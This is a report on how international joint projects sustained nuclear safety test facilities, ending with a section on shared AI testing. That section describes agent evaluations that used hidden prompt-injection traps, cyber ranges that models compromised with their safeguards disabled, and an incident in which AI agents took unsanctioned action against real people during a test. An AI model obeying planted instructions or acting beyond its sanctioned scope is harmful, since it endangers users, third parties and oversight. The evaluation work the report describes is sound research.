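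The experts had not considered LSTF at risk, but it was soon in danger of closing too. The Japanese institute that ran it proposed a joint project, and the CSNI agreed to the first ROSA programme.

### How many facilities survived

By 2007, about 35% of the facilities listed in the 2001 survey had closed. Those that the experts had singled out did better, according to the follow-up tables in the NEA's 2021 report:

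| Outcome | Named in 2001, checked in 2007 | Named in 2007, checked in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6 | 13 |
| Closed or left without support | 2 | 7 |
| Replaced by a new rig | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **21** |

In the first period, joint projects supported five of the six surviving facilities: PANDA, PKL, LSTF and two core-melt facilities (RASPLAV in Russia and MACE in the United States). The sixth, KROTOS in France, was on standby. In the second period, 11 of the 13 surviving facilities had hosted joint projects or were about to.

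The count for the second period is incomplete. Elsewhere in the report, the experts mention three more facilities from the 2007 survey that closed and three more that survived, for a total of 16 survivors out of 27.

Only one of the seven cooling rigs in the table closed, compared with three of the six reactors used for testing fuel. In 2007, the cooling rigs PKL and PANDA each cost $1–2 million a year to run, which a dozen countries can easily share. All the reactors cost more, and an old reactor may also need major repairs that a joint project cannot pay for.

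| Facility | When it closed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| JMTR, a Japanese test reactor | Last ran in August 2006, decision to dismantle it in April 2017 | Needed large-scale strengthening against earthquakes |
| Phebus, France | Before the 2021 survey | National decision, after too few partners offered to fund more tests |
| NRU, a Canadian test reactor | 2018 | National decision |
| Halden, Norway | 2018 | Losses and future costs |
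| RD-14M, Canada | 2019 | Canadian industry and the regulator saw no open safety issue that justified keeping it |
| CTF and LSCF in Canada, COMET in Germany | Between the 2007 and 2021 surveys | National decisions |

JMTR had already run for the last time when the 2007 survey recommended monitoring it in the long term, according to dates in a presentation at IGORR (2025), a conference on research reactors. Closing a facility can also take a long time. At the end of 2024, the French regulator ASN still counted Phebus among eight experimental reactors that were preparing for or undergoing decommissioning, so the Joint Research Centre's description of it as dismantled seems premature.

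Some closures did little harm because other facilities could take over. The 2021 group noted, for instance, that researchers could use a newer Korean rig to study some of the same questions as ARTIST, a Swiss model of a steam generator. But the group also expected the Jules Horowitz reactor to start by the mid-2020s and fill part of the gap in fuel testing, and its start has since been delayed to 2032 at the earliest.

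### Would they have closed anyway?

The 2021 group credits the CSNI's actions with keeping open several facilities "that would otherwise have been lost". No one can know what would have happened without the surveys, but the claim is most convincing for PKL and PANDA, which were both expected to close within two years. The CSNI set up a project specifically for them, and both were still running two decades later.

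The 2007 survey allows a rough check, because it listed 12 facilities in short-term danger but recommended preserving only four:

- **Recommended:** PANDA, the German rig QUENCH and apparently the French rig MISTRA were still available in 2021. Phebus had closed.
- **Not recommended:** Four of the eight had closed. PKL survived with the help of joint projects. PUMA, another American rig called APEX and the French core-melt rig VULCANO survived apparently without them.

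Three out of four is better than four out of eight, but the numbers are far too small to prove anything. PUMA, APEX and VULCANO survived, so a facility in "danger" was not certain to close. The 2021 group thought that industry had probably supported the two American rigs, while national and EU projects had used VULCANO. The 2007 survey was also inconsistent in applying the label, since it lists PKL as in short-term danger in one table and as not in short-term danger in another.

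In its follow-up tables, the NEA also attributes most closures to national decisions but most survivals to joint projects. Yet every survival needed a national or company decision too, because hosts typically pay about half the cost of a project. Joint projects probably saved facilities that a host wanted to keep but could not afford alone. The surveys were useful in helping the CSNI decide where to offer that support, even if they were only part of the reason facilities survived.

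In 2001 the experts wanted cooling rigs in North America, Europe and Asia for each major type of reactor. By 2007 they considered this impractical and asked for at least one rig for each type worldwide.

### The cooling rigs since 2021

The 2021 survey listed PKL, LSTF and PANDA as at risk of closing in the short term. PKL is the only one known to have closed. In its summary of a week of webinars in January 2023, the NEA expected PKL to close in 2024 but did not give Framatome's reason for closing it. The last project at PKL finished at the end of 2024, according to the NEA.

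The NEA also expected LSTF to close soon, but the rig was still there in December 2025, when workshop participants toured it (NEA, *Inside JAEA's LSTF*). The tour does not show that the rig has money for new tests, and the last NEA project built around it ended in 2012. The rig's prospects were already unclear in 2021. According to the survey's summary, Japan was expected to propose another joint project, but according to its final chapter, Japan had not yet decided whether to keep supporting the rig.

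PANDA got another project after 2021. The NEA listed that project among seven due to finish in 2024 or 2025, so PANDA would soon need another.

Members have also lost access to PSB-VVER, the large Russian rig, probably because Russia was suspended from the NEA in 2022. The 2001 group had included Russian facilities partly because they were large, relevant and potentially cheap to use. None of the surveys' criteria covered the risk that a facility might stay open but become unavailable for political reasons.

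These losses leave little in reserve for the aim of one rig per reactor type:

| Reactor type | Whole-system cooling rigs on the 2007 list | Position since |
|---|---|---|
| Western pressurised-water | LSTF, PKL, ATLAS | PKL gone, LSTF uncertain, ATLAS has a project until 2028 |
| Russian pressurised-water | PSB-VVER, PACTEL | PACTEL, in Finland, remains, but represents a smaller Russian design |
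| Boiling-water | PANDA | Depends on further projects |
| Pressurised heavy-water | RD-14M | Closed |

The 2021 group knew of a heavy-water rig in India that was similar to RD-14M but less powerful. It did not know whether that rig was working. Closing RD-14M may have been reasonable for Canada, since a test facility is hard to justify when there are no open questions to study. But a new question could arise, and other countries with heavy-water reactors would then have to find or build another rig.

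### Keeping the data

After a facility closes, engineers can still use its measurements to check their codes. Most joint projects send their results to the NEA Data Bank, which also distributes nuclear data and computer programs.

Stored test data need upkeep and documentation to remain useful. The 2001 experts warned that members were already losing old results as facilities closed, specialists retired and nobody paid to keep the data and documents in a form that current software could use. A modeller can do little with a temperature curve without knowing where the thermometer was, when a valve opened or how much heat the rig lost. The NEA therefore wants projects to hand over their raw measurements as well as the processed results, with technical reports and information about quality. Ki-Yong Choi of KAERI, which runs ATLAS, said at the webinars that documenting the data was as important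 as producing them, and that the problem was urgent because many experts were retiring.

Outside teams that try to calculate an experiment from an archive soon notice if a drawing or a starting condition is missing. The NEA recommends doing such checks more systematically, through standard problems and similar exercises. It makes sense to do them early, while the people who ran the test can still answer questions.

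In 2001 the experts recommended an international effort, led by the Data Bank, to preserve essential results. Twenty years later, after the closure of Halden prompted a new review, their successors recommended that every joint project have a preservation plan and send the NEA a copy of its primary data. This recommendation suggests that earlier projects had not always done so.

The NEA has since been collecting Halden's records, which it describes as the results of 65 years of research, and working out how to distribute them. Commercial secrecy and export controls can restrict access to such data. Large databases also need skilled people to maintain them, so the NEA has suggested joint projects to pay for databases on fuel, cooling and ageing materials.

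Even a complete archive of past tests cannot answer every new question. The 2007 survey noted that many cooling rigs had too few instruments to check detailed three-dimensional flow calculations, and measurements that were not taken during a test cannot be added later. The NEA also wants to find out how far data from models of large reactors apply to small modular reactors, whose passive cooling systems work under different conditions.

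### A framework for cooling rigs

About 450 experts attended the January 2023 webinars. They recommended considering frameworks like FIDES for other kinds of safety research, with cooling systems as a priority. Under such a framework, members would support a set of complementary facilities in several countries instead of trying to keep rigs open one at a time. As a first step, the NEA suggested bringing facility owners together to find out which facilities would be open to joint research.

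As with FIDES, the owners would still need enough money to keep their facilities running between experiments.

Members of the PKL and ATLAS projects discussed the idea in Barcelona in November 2023. In June 2024, the group responsible for the last PKL project met in Erlangen to consider a proposal for a new project, according to the NEA's *Towards a more integrated approach to safety research in thermal-hydraulic processes* (2024). The project that followed, SYSTHER, has several hosts, a step towards the 2023 proposal, but it is a single joint project, and ATLAS continues under a separate one. The ATHENA framework that Adorni and colleagues described in 2026 was only a design, so members had not yet set up a FIDES-like framework for cooling rigs.

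## Test facilities owned by the European Union

In joint projects, each facility remains with its host, which can close it when money runs short. The European Union also has its own nuclear laboratories, which belong to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Their legal basis is the treaty of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has the same member countries as the Union but a separate research programme. The current programme began in 2021 and has been extended to the end of 2027.

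### Four sites

The Centre's nuclear work developed at Ispra in Italy, Karlsruhe in Germany, Geel in Belgium and Petten in the Netherlands. The European Commission's *Multiannual Program of the JRC 1980 1983* (1980) set aside about 511 million European units of account, a forerunner of the euro, for four years of work by 2,260 staff. Reactor safety received about 30% of the money.

Staff at Geel measure how neutrons react with different materials, which engineers need to know to calculate a chain reaction. Their main machine, GELINA, uses a beam of electrons to produce bursts of neutrons. The neutrons travel along paths 10 to 400 metres long, and researchers work out their energy from their travel time. Up to ten experiments can run at once. A second accelerator, MONNET, produces neutrons of nearly uniform energy.

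Karlsruhe specialises in plutonium and other very heavy elements. Petten has materials laboratories and the High Flux Reactor. Ispra used to have the largest projects, including the ESSOR heavy-water reactor and the LOBI rig for loss-of-coolant tests, which the German research ministry helped to finance.

These laboratories supplement national ones. In *EU Member States' Research and Development Activities in Reactor Safety*, Simola (2017) found that each country organised its own research and that only a few had a well-defined national programme. The Centre had formal agreements with ten of the main national research organisations.

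### Who pays for the Petten reactor

The Commission owns the High Flux Reactor under a 99-year lease that the Netherlands granted to Euratom in 1961. A Dutch company, NRG, holds the operating licence and runs the reactor. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the whole Community paid for the reactor until 1971. Since then, only interested countries have financed it, through supplementary programmes.

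| Programme | Contributions, millions | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1983 | 52.2 units of account | West Germany 50%, Netherlands 50% |
| 2020–2023 | €27.9 | Netherlands 96%, France 4% |
| 2024–2027 | €26.8 | Netherlands 98%, France 2% |

The figures for 2020–2023 come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2020/960* (2020). The Netherlands thus pays nearly all the government contributions to a reactor that belongs to the whole Union, whereas Norway, which owned the reactor at Halden, paid only about 30% of the cost of the joint programme there.

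The Commission has declared that it will not use its institutional budget to run, maintain or repair the European Union's high flux reactor at Petten, though its laboratories can buy time in the reactor. The Council of the European Union's *2024-2027 high flux reactor supplementary research programme at Petten* (2025) fixes the Dutch and French contributions in advance, regardless of the reactor's costs. It also suspends further payments if NRG notifies the Dutch regulator that the reactor has shut permanently. An expensive repair would therefore be paid for mostly by NRG and anyone willing to rescue it, much as at Halden.

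### How isotopes keep it running

The Petten reactor earns its commercial income by making radioactive isotopes for medicine. Operators place targets in the reactor, where neutrons turn some of the targets' atoms into these isotopes. The Commission estimates that Petten supplies isotopes for more than 65% of the ten million medical diagnoses that use them in Europe each year. It expects this income and government contributions of about €6.7 million a year to cover the reactor's costs until the end of 2027.

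The hospitals that Petten supplies need deliveries all year because the most widely used isotopes decay too quickly to store. Halden had no comparable business. Shortages have also drawn governments' attention to isotope supply. A long shutdown of Canada's NRU reactor led to a worldwide shortage in 2009, and repairs at Petten disrupted supplies in 2023.

The isotope business also keeps the reactor available for research. FIDES-II plans two sets of materials tests there. World Nuclear News' *Fuel and materials for US SMR designs to be tested in Dutch reactor* (2026) reports that NRG will also run tests for two American customers, on graphite and vessel steel for Kairos Power and on fuel for NANO Nuclear Energy's microreactor.

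### A national replacement and a European clean-up

The reactor's successor, PALLAS, is a Dutch project. The government wanted private investors to pay for it, but in December 2020 the health minister told parliament that the search for them had failed, according to DutchNews.nl's *Private finance steers clear of Petten medical isotope project* (2020). By 2024 the government planned to provide about €2 billion itself. The Commission was expected to approve this aid if the Netherlands promised not to sell isotopes below cost, according to NL Times' *EU approves €2 billion Dutch subsidy for new nuclear reactor in Petten* (2024). An American manufacturer, SHINE Technologies, had complained about the subsidy. An older estimate of the project's cost was €600 million, according to *Local Dutch government says "no" to Pallas-reactor*, a report on the website of the campaign group Laka.

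NRG PALLAS, as the operator now calls itself, received permission in July 2025 to start building the reactor after finishing the foundations. The reactor was originally meant to be working in 2030. In June 2026, members of parliament discussed a further delay of about six months to the detailed design. According to the record of the debate, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), Canadian power reactors have begun to produce lutetium-177, an isotope for treating cancer, and this new competition is pushing down the price. The company is revising its business plan and considering raising the reactor's power from 25 to 30 megawatts.

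Members disagreed about how much PALLAS should do for nuclear research. One wanted to build on Petten's nuclear expertise, while another saw isotope production as the reactor's real purpose and other benefits as a bonus. Safety researchers therefore cannot assume that PALLAS will give them the same access as the old reactor.

The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026), a letter from the health minister, confirms that the old reactor will close once PALLAS is ready and that the Commission, as owner, guarantees the cost of decommissioning it. The Netherlands and France already contribute through the supplementary programmes, which pay into a decommissioning fund. If the fund is too small, the Union's budget, and thus all its members, would presumably cover the rest.

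Outsiders cannot judge how large that bill might be because the estimates are confidential. The minister let members of parliament read them for only about two weeks. The guarantee also may not cover all the waste. In 2017, Dutch officials expected the state to need €100 million for radioactive waste from Petten, according to DutchNews.nl's *Updating and cleaning up Dutch nuclear industry could cost state €400m* (2017). Still, the Netherlands is better protected than Norway, which has to pay for most of the clean-up at Halden.

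### Super-Sara

The Centre's most ambitious accident test, the Super-Sara project, never took place. Researchers at Ispra planned to put groups of fuel rods in the ESSOR reactor and study how the rods behaved when they lost their cooling water. The Community already had the reactor and wanted large, central projects that would bring together engineers from its member countries. Italy paid for the test loop, and American and Japanese organisations agreed to co-operate.

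Some governments had doubts from the start. In November 1979 the British minister Norman Lamont told Parliament that the problem could already be studied at other facilities, or soon could be. According to Hansard (1979), Parliament's official record, he was not convinced that Super-Sara was good value, and several other countries had also expressed concern. The Council of member governments included the project in its 1980–1983 programme but required another review before the end of 1980.

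By November 1982 the European Commission needed more money. In *Revision of the current JRC programme for 1983* (1982), it asked for an extra 27.5 million ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro) for 1982 and 1983, and for total spending of about 30 million a year from 1984 to 1986. It also asked for up to about 100 temporary staff. The first tests in the reactor, planned for 1986, were meant to show that the method worked.

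Continuing the project until the first tests would cost roughly 115 million ECU. Stopping it would cost about 7 million in 1983, plus 23 million to decommission ESSOR, which would have to be done eventually anyway. Continuing therefore made sense only if the results were worth the extra cost. The Commission warned that cancelling would waste the 70 million ECU already spent on the project and about 300 million invested in ESSOR, but this was a poor argument for continuing because that money had already been spent.

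Three scientists, from Germany, Denmark and France, examined this question in December 1982. They concluded that Super-Sara would add only modestly to knowledge of reactor safety, offered little benefit for its cost and could go well over budget (Hansard, 1983). On 8 February 1983 ministers asked the Commission for a programme without Super-Sara, and on 10 March they ended the project (Hansard, 1983).

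Their decision seems reasonable. France was already testing fuel in Phebus, and the reviewers recommended that a European team analyse results from Phebus and other major experiments instead. France therefore had an interest in the outcome, but the Commission itself adopted the recommendation in *The Future Activities of the Joint Research Centre* (1983) and later helped pay for the Phebus fission product tests. The Centre kept LOBI and turned to work that needed no reactor, including databases on how often plant components fail and a project on inspecting steel components, described in CORDIS's *Research programme (Euratom, EEC) to be implemented by the Joint Research Centre*.

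### No seat at LOFT

The LOFT project's board first met the day after ministers asked for a programme without Super-Sara. The Commission had attended the planning talks and, as Fell and Modro report, expressed firm interest in joining. But the board would not give Ispra a separate seat unless every Community country took part. Only three of the ten did: West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom.

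Fell and Modro do not explain the condition. The board may have worried that Germany, Italy and Britain would pay and be represented twice, once as members and once through the Community. The Commission's laboratory could not join on its own behalf, and within about a month it had also lost its own project. Later projects were more flexible. The Joint Research Centre has its own seat in FIDES-II, although most EU countries do not take part.

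### How outside researchers get in

Outside scientists can apply to use some of the Centre's laboratories through its open-access programmes. One of these, EUFRAT, covers the accelerators at Geel, where visitors can use existing instruments or set up their own. At the Petten reactor, by contrast, outside customers pay for irradiation.

OFFERR, a project that Euratom funded from September 2022 to August 2026, extended the idea to facilities that the Union does not own. The French power company EDF co-ordinated it, and the Joint Research Centre was a partner. SNETP's *European User Facility Network Catalogue of Facilities* (2025), one of the project's main results, lists more than 230 facilities. They include Finland's PACTEL cooling rig, France's EPICUR iodine experiment, the Czech LVR-15 reactor and the Centre's laboratories. Each entry describes the equipment, gives a contact and indicates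 whether the owner offers it for "fast track" work.

This kind of access suits a researcher with a specific experiment in mind, who would otherwise have to persuade a dozen countries to start a joint project. It helps the facility much less, because visitors leave when their experiment is over, whereas members of a joint project commit money for several years. SNETP's president, Bernard Salha, writes in the catalogue that many of the facilities are ageing and that some key ones date back 60 years. He calls for sound funding of their operation and maintenance.

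### Union ownership compared with joint projects

Petten has outlasted Halden, but isotope sales and Dutch funding explain this better than European ownership does. Super-Sara was also European-owned, and ministers ended it with a single decision. The clearest advantage of European ownership is the decommissioning guarantee, because a joint project normally leaves the host to pay for decommissioning.

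The Centre has to pay for permanent staff and sites whether or not they have enough work. In 1983 the Commission acknowledged that Ispra's infrastructure was expensive because the site had been designed for much more research than it was doing. When Super-Sara ended, the Commission proposed moving its 90-person team to other safety work, 40 of them outside the nuclear field. A joint project doesn't have to keep staff or sites after it ends, but its host may have to, and project budgets rarely include that expense.

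Joint projects can start faster than Union-owned ones. The first joint test at LOFT took place ten months after the United States approached the NEA. Super-Sara entered the Centre's programme in March 1980 and was still more than three years from its first test when ministers cancelled it. This comparison overstates the advantage of joint projects, since LOFT was already running and Super-Sara needed new equipment and a licence. The NEA also took three years to assemble a replacement for Halden. But even routine decisions can be slow in the Union. The Petten programme expired at the end of 2023, and the Council adopted the next one on 22 May 2025 (*Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/1134*, 2025), backdating it by almost 17 months.

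A country that opposes nuclear power can stay out of a joint project but not out of the Centre's common programme. The British government explained, for instance, that it could not withdraw from Super-Sara alone because the money came entirely from Community funds (Hansard, 1983). Uninterested countries do not have to pay for supplementary programmes, but any of them could still block one because the Council must approve each programme unanimously.

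Opponents of nuclear power do not appear to have used this veto against Petten, perhaps because the reactor is so important to hospitals. Britain also criticised Super-Sara, but it was planning a new reactor and had just joined LOFT, so its objection was to this particular project. Countries that reject nuclear power can still support safety tests, as Austria did by joining LOFT.

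## Could AI testing institutes share facilities in the same way?

Several governments have set up institutes that measure the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Like nuclear regulators, these institutes have to judge a technology that private companies own and that can cause harm abroad. Ten of them belong to an international network and have run tests together. So far they have shared mainly methods, software and staff time.

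### The network and its exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became the network's co-ordinator.

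*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the network's British member, the AI Security Institute, reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out everything a model can do. The account mentions no common budget, and members apparently pay for their own work.

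The network has published three joint exercises:

| Date | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, cybersecurity | Singapore (languages) |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks and fraud, cybersecurity | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the report on the second exercise, examines how well models refused harmful requests in languages such as Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili. The third exercise dealt with agents, AI models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on leaks and fraud.

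The institutes assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public collections, and translated them from English into eight languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Singapore's institute ran two models on the tasks with its own software, Moonshot. Staff at the institutes then read the records of these runs in their own languages and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Two other AI models judged the same records. Singapore kept the AI verdicts off the main sheet so they would not influence the human judges.

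The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The AI judges disagreed with the people in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient.

These pass rates are a poor measure of safety on their own, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Singapore also ran each model only once per language. With 156 tasks, a result near 46% has a sampling error of about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. The exercise is best read as a study of methods, which is how Seah and colleagues present it.

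The exercise resembled the NEA's standard problems, except that nobody had to predict the results in advance. Two people reading the same record sometimes reached different verdicts, which is similar to the user effect.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise by the whole network. Members have since worked mostly in pairs. Singapore and South Korea tested how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine office tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by Britain and the United States, and an agreement between Britain and Australia to share research findings.

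The British institute also gives away much of its software. It released Inspect, a program for running AI tests, in April 2024, and parts of its own research system in June 2026. Shared funding is harder to find. The clearest example is the Alignment Project, a British-led coalition that has raised £27 million, roughly as much as the members of FIDES-II contribute over six years. Its money goes to research on making AI systems behave as intended, not to test facilities.

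### Zero Energy

The most elaborate AI tests include cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

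Zero Energy is the hardest so far. It imitates a company network with stronger security and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no weakness that the builders planted for a model to find. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. Two of OpenAI's models then beat it the first time the institute tried them:

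| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The models had some advantages that an attacker would usually lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is still strong evidence of a jump in ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

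Zero Energy can no longer be used to measure how much better the next model is at breaking in, since the score cannot rise above 12 out of 12. It can still be used to test whether a model breaks in faster or more cheaply. The institute could also add defenders, or use the range to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In mid-2026 the institute found that two open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A range that the best closed models have beaten may therefore remain useful for testing open-weight models for some months.

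### What is expensive and reusable

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy used about $2,000 of computing at the median price, roughly what LOFT cost every 20 minutes before adjusting for inflation. The main expense is the specialists who build the range. Even 20 people working on it full time for five months would amount to about eight person-years, which a single government can afford. The strongest reason for sharing nuclear tests is that no country could pay for them alone, and that reason is therefore much weaker for cyber ranges.

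Other parts of AI testing are also costly to produce and could serve several institutes:

- **Human baselines:** The British institute expresses cyber ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human experts' time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Somebody has to pay experts to do the tasks first. If a task takes a week, each attempt costs a week of an expert's time.
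- **Secret questions:** Developers may train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident. The US standards agency NIST launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models on data it keeps to itself, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.
- **Computing power:** The British institute found that measured ability changes when evaluators let an agent use more computing. An institute with a small budget could therefore underestimate a model.
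- **Secure test environments:** During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The British institute disclosed the incident and has since changed its security. Good containment needs engineers whom a small institute may not be able to hire.
- **Physical equipment:** NLR's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* describes an American laboratory that combines power-grid hardware with simulated systems. Such equipment is the closest of these to a nuclear test rig, because nobody can copy it like a file.

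Human baselines are probably the best of these to share. An unaided expert in 2030 should take about as long to do a given task as one does now, so the measurement stays useful even after models have mastered the task.

### The nuclear conditions

The joint projects suggest six conditions that make sharing work. The judgements about AI in this table are inferences from that record:

| Condition | Nuclear safety tests | AI tests |
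|---|---|---|
| High fixed cost | Yes, especially for reactors | Moderate for software, high for physical equipment |
| Results that many can use | Yes, after allowing for differences between plants | Yes, because people in many countries use the same models |
| A subject that stays the same for decades | Yes | No |
| Material that can travel to the test site | Yes, with licences and shielding | Easily for open-weight models, rarely for others |
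| Few and trusting members | Mostly, until Russia's suspension | Few, but with less trust over cyber secrets |
| Results that members can publish later | Yes | Findings can be published, but live tests cannot |

AI testing has an advantage on the second condition, because an AI institute can test the same model that people will use and does not have to scale up its results. The uncertainty comes from the test environment, which can differ from the real one. A simulated company, for example, has no staff who might notice an intruder.

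### Tests that wear out

European teams reused the 1996 Phebus measurements more than 25 years later because fuel and steam still behave the same way. An AI test result describes one model, which its developer may replace within months.

In February 2026 the British institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that this might have been a single jump.

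If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/4.7 in *t* months:

| Period | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Building Zero Energy | 5 | 2 times |
| From the first American approach to the NEA to the first joint LOFT test | 10 | 4 times |
| Replacing Halden with FIDES | 36 | 200 times |

The trend is too unreliable to extrapolate over three years. But even the first row implies that a range has to be well beyond the abilities of today's best models when work on it begins, or it will be out of date when it opens. A consortium that negotiated each new test from scratch, as the LOFT partners did, would usually be too late.

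Complete records of an agent's actions stay useful longer because later researchers can score the same run again with better methods, just as engineers can check new simulation codes against raw measurements from a closed rig. Old records could also show how behaviour changed from one generation of models to the next. Institutes would need to save the records with the exact test settings, including how much computing each agent could use.

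### Moving the test instead of the model

Partners in nuclear projects could ship fuel to the reactor. Copying an AI model is far easier, and anyone with a copy has the whole product, so companies guard the file closely. Governments mostly have to accept access on the companies' terms.

In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute could use it, while CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks, could not. If access is this uneven within one government, ten countries are unlikely to get access on equal terms.

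Britain and the United States have done this. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together and share access to them. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

For a larger group, it may be easier to send the test to the model. An institute that already has access could run a partner's range in its own secure environment and return the results, so the company would have to trust only that institute. This idea is an inference, and it reverses the nuclear arrangement. It would leave the partner dependent on another institute's measurements, as foreign members were at Halden.

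Open-weight models avoid this difficulty because every institute can run its own copy. If Britain and Japan got different results for such a model, they could repeat each other's tests within days.

### Proposals to change who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues argue that how institutes share tests matters as much as how much they share. They distinguish control over a test's design from control over the resources needed to run it, such as computing power and access to models. In 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa, the African teams that controlled only the design had at most partial independence.

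They then recorded what each institute did in the network's three exercises and found a similar division. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU ran theirs in the third. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Kiswahili was also one of the three languages in which the AI judges were least reliable, so the people best able to spot the judges' errors had little control over the tools.

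They therefore propose that every participant should have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise and be free to analyse and publish its results. They also propose that governments should fund institutes for several years and give them their own computing power, because grants and free credits run out while companies keep releasing models. They want companies to offer evaluators renewable access that lasts for years.

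The evidence for these proposals is suggestive. Like Kenya, Canada did not run any models in the exercises, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either country wanted to run them. Adan and colleagues also count the ability to run tests as part of independence, so their result is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge.

The nuclear record supports them only in part. FIDES-II members that host no experiments still have a right to data and a vote, which can apparently replace much of what they would gain from owning a facility. But the falsified tests at Halden are a good argument for direct access, because an institute that can rerun a test does not have to rely on the host's report.

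### Security and rivalry

Sharing more widely also means more people handle dangerous information. The record of a successful run on a cyber range shows how to break into a well-protected network, while a cladding temperature from a nuclear safety test is of little use to an attacker. Governments will therefore want to restrict cyber results more than nuclear safety data, and may refuse to share some of them.

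Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as cyber data and questions about chemical or biological weapons. This is sensible for publication, but it works less well between partners, because an institute that receives only a score cannot check how the host arrived at it.

Institutes would have to keep a question set secret for as long as they use it, because it loses much of its value as soon as it gets out. Nuclear data from FIDES-II, by contrast, are still useful after the project's years of secrecy. Institutes could publish the questions after they stop using them, so that outsiders could check old results, but they would have to keep writing new ones.

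Members may also want different things from the network. NIST (2026) says the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in it. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting and later tested Kimi K3 with Britain, so it has not withdrawn. China is not a member, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests by its title that closer co-operation is unlikely to begin soon.

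Political conflict could also cut institutes off from a partner's range, as it cut FIDES off from its Russian reactor. They could protect themselves cheaply by keeping a copy of each important range in at least two countries.

A shared range could also spread the same mistakes to everyone who uses it, as a shared model of Phebus could in the MUSA exercise. The security company Irregular currently provides some independent checking with its own cyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That fits the British result, although the gap between the models is much smaller than on Zero Energy. If both groups had used the same range, their agreement would have been weaker evidence.

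Institutes could also share costs more simply, without an international agreement, by renting test networks from private companies. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made networks as well as custom ones. But AI developers could presumably rent the same networks and train their models on them, so a government test would still need some networks that developers can't rent.

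### Which form suits which task

**Compared predictions** are the easiest form to copy. An institute with a new range could describe it to the others and ask them to predict what share of runs a given model would complete, how long it would take and what it would cost. The host would then run the test and publish the predictions next to the results. The people who built Zero Energy misjudged how long it would last, which shows why this would be useful.

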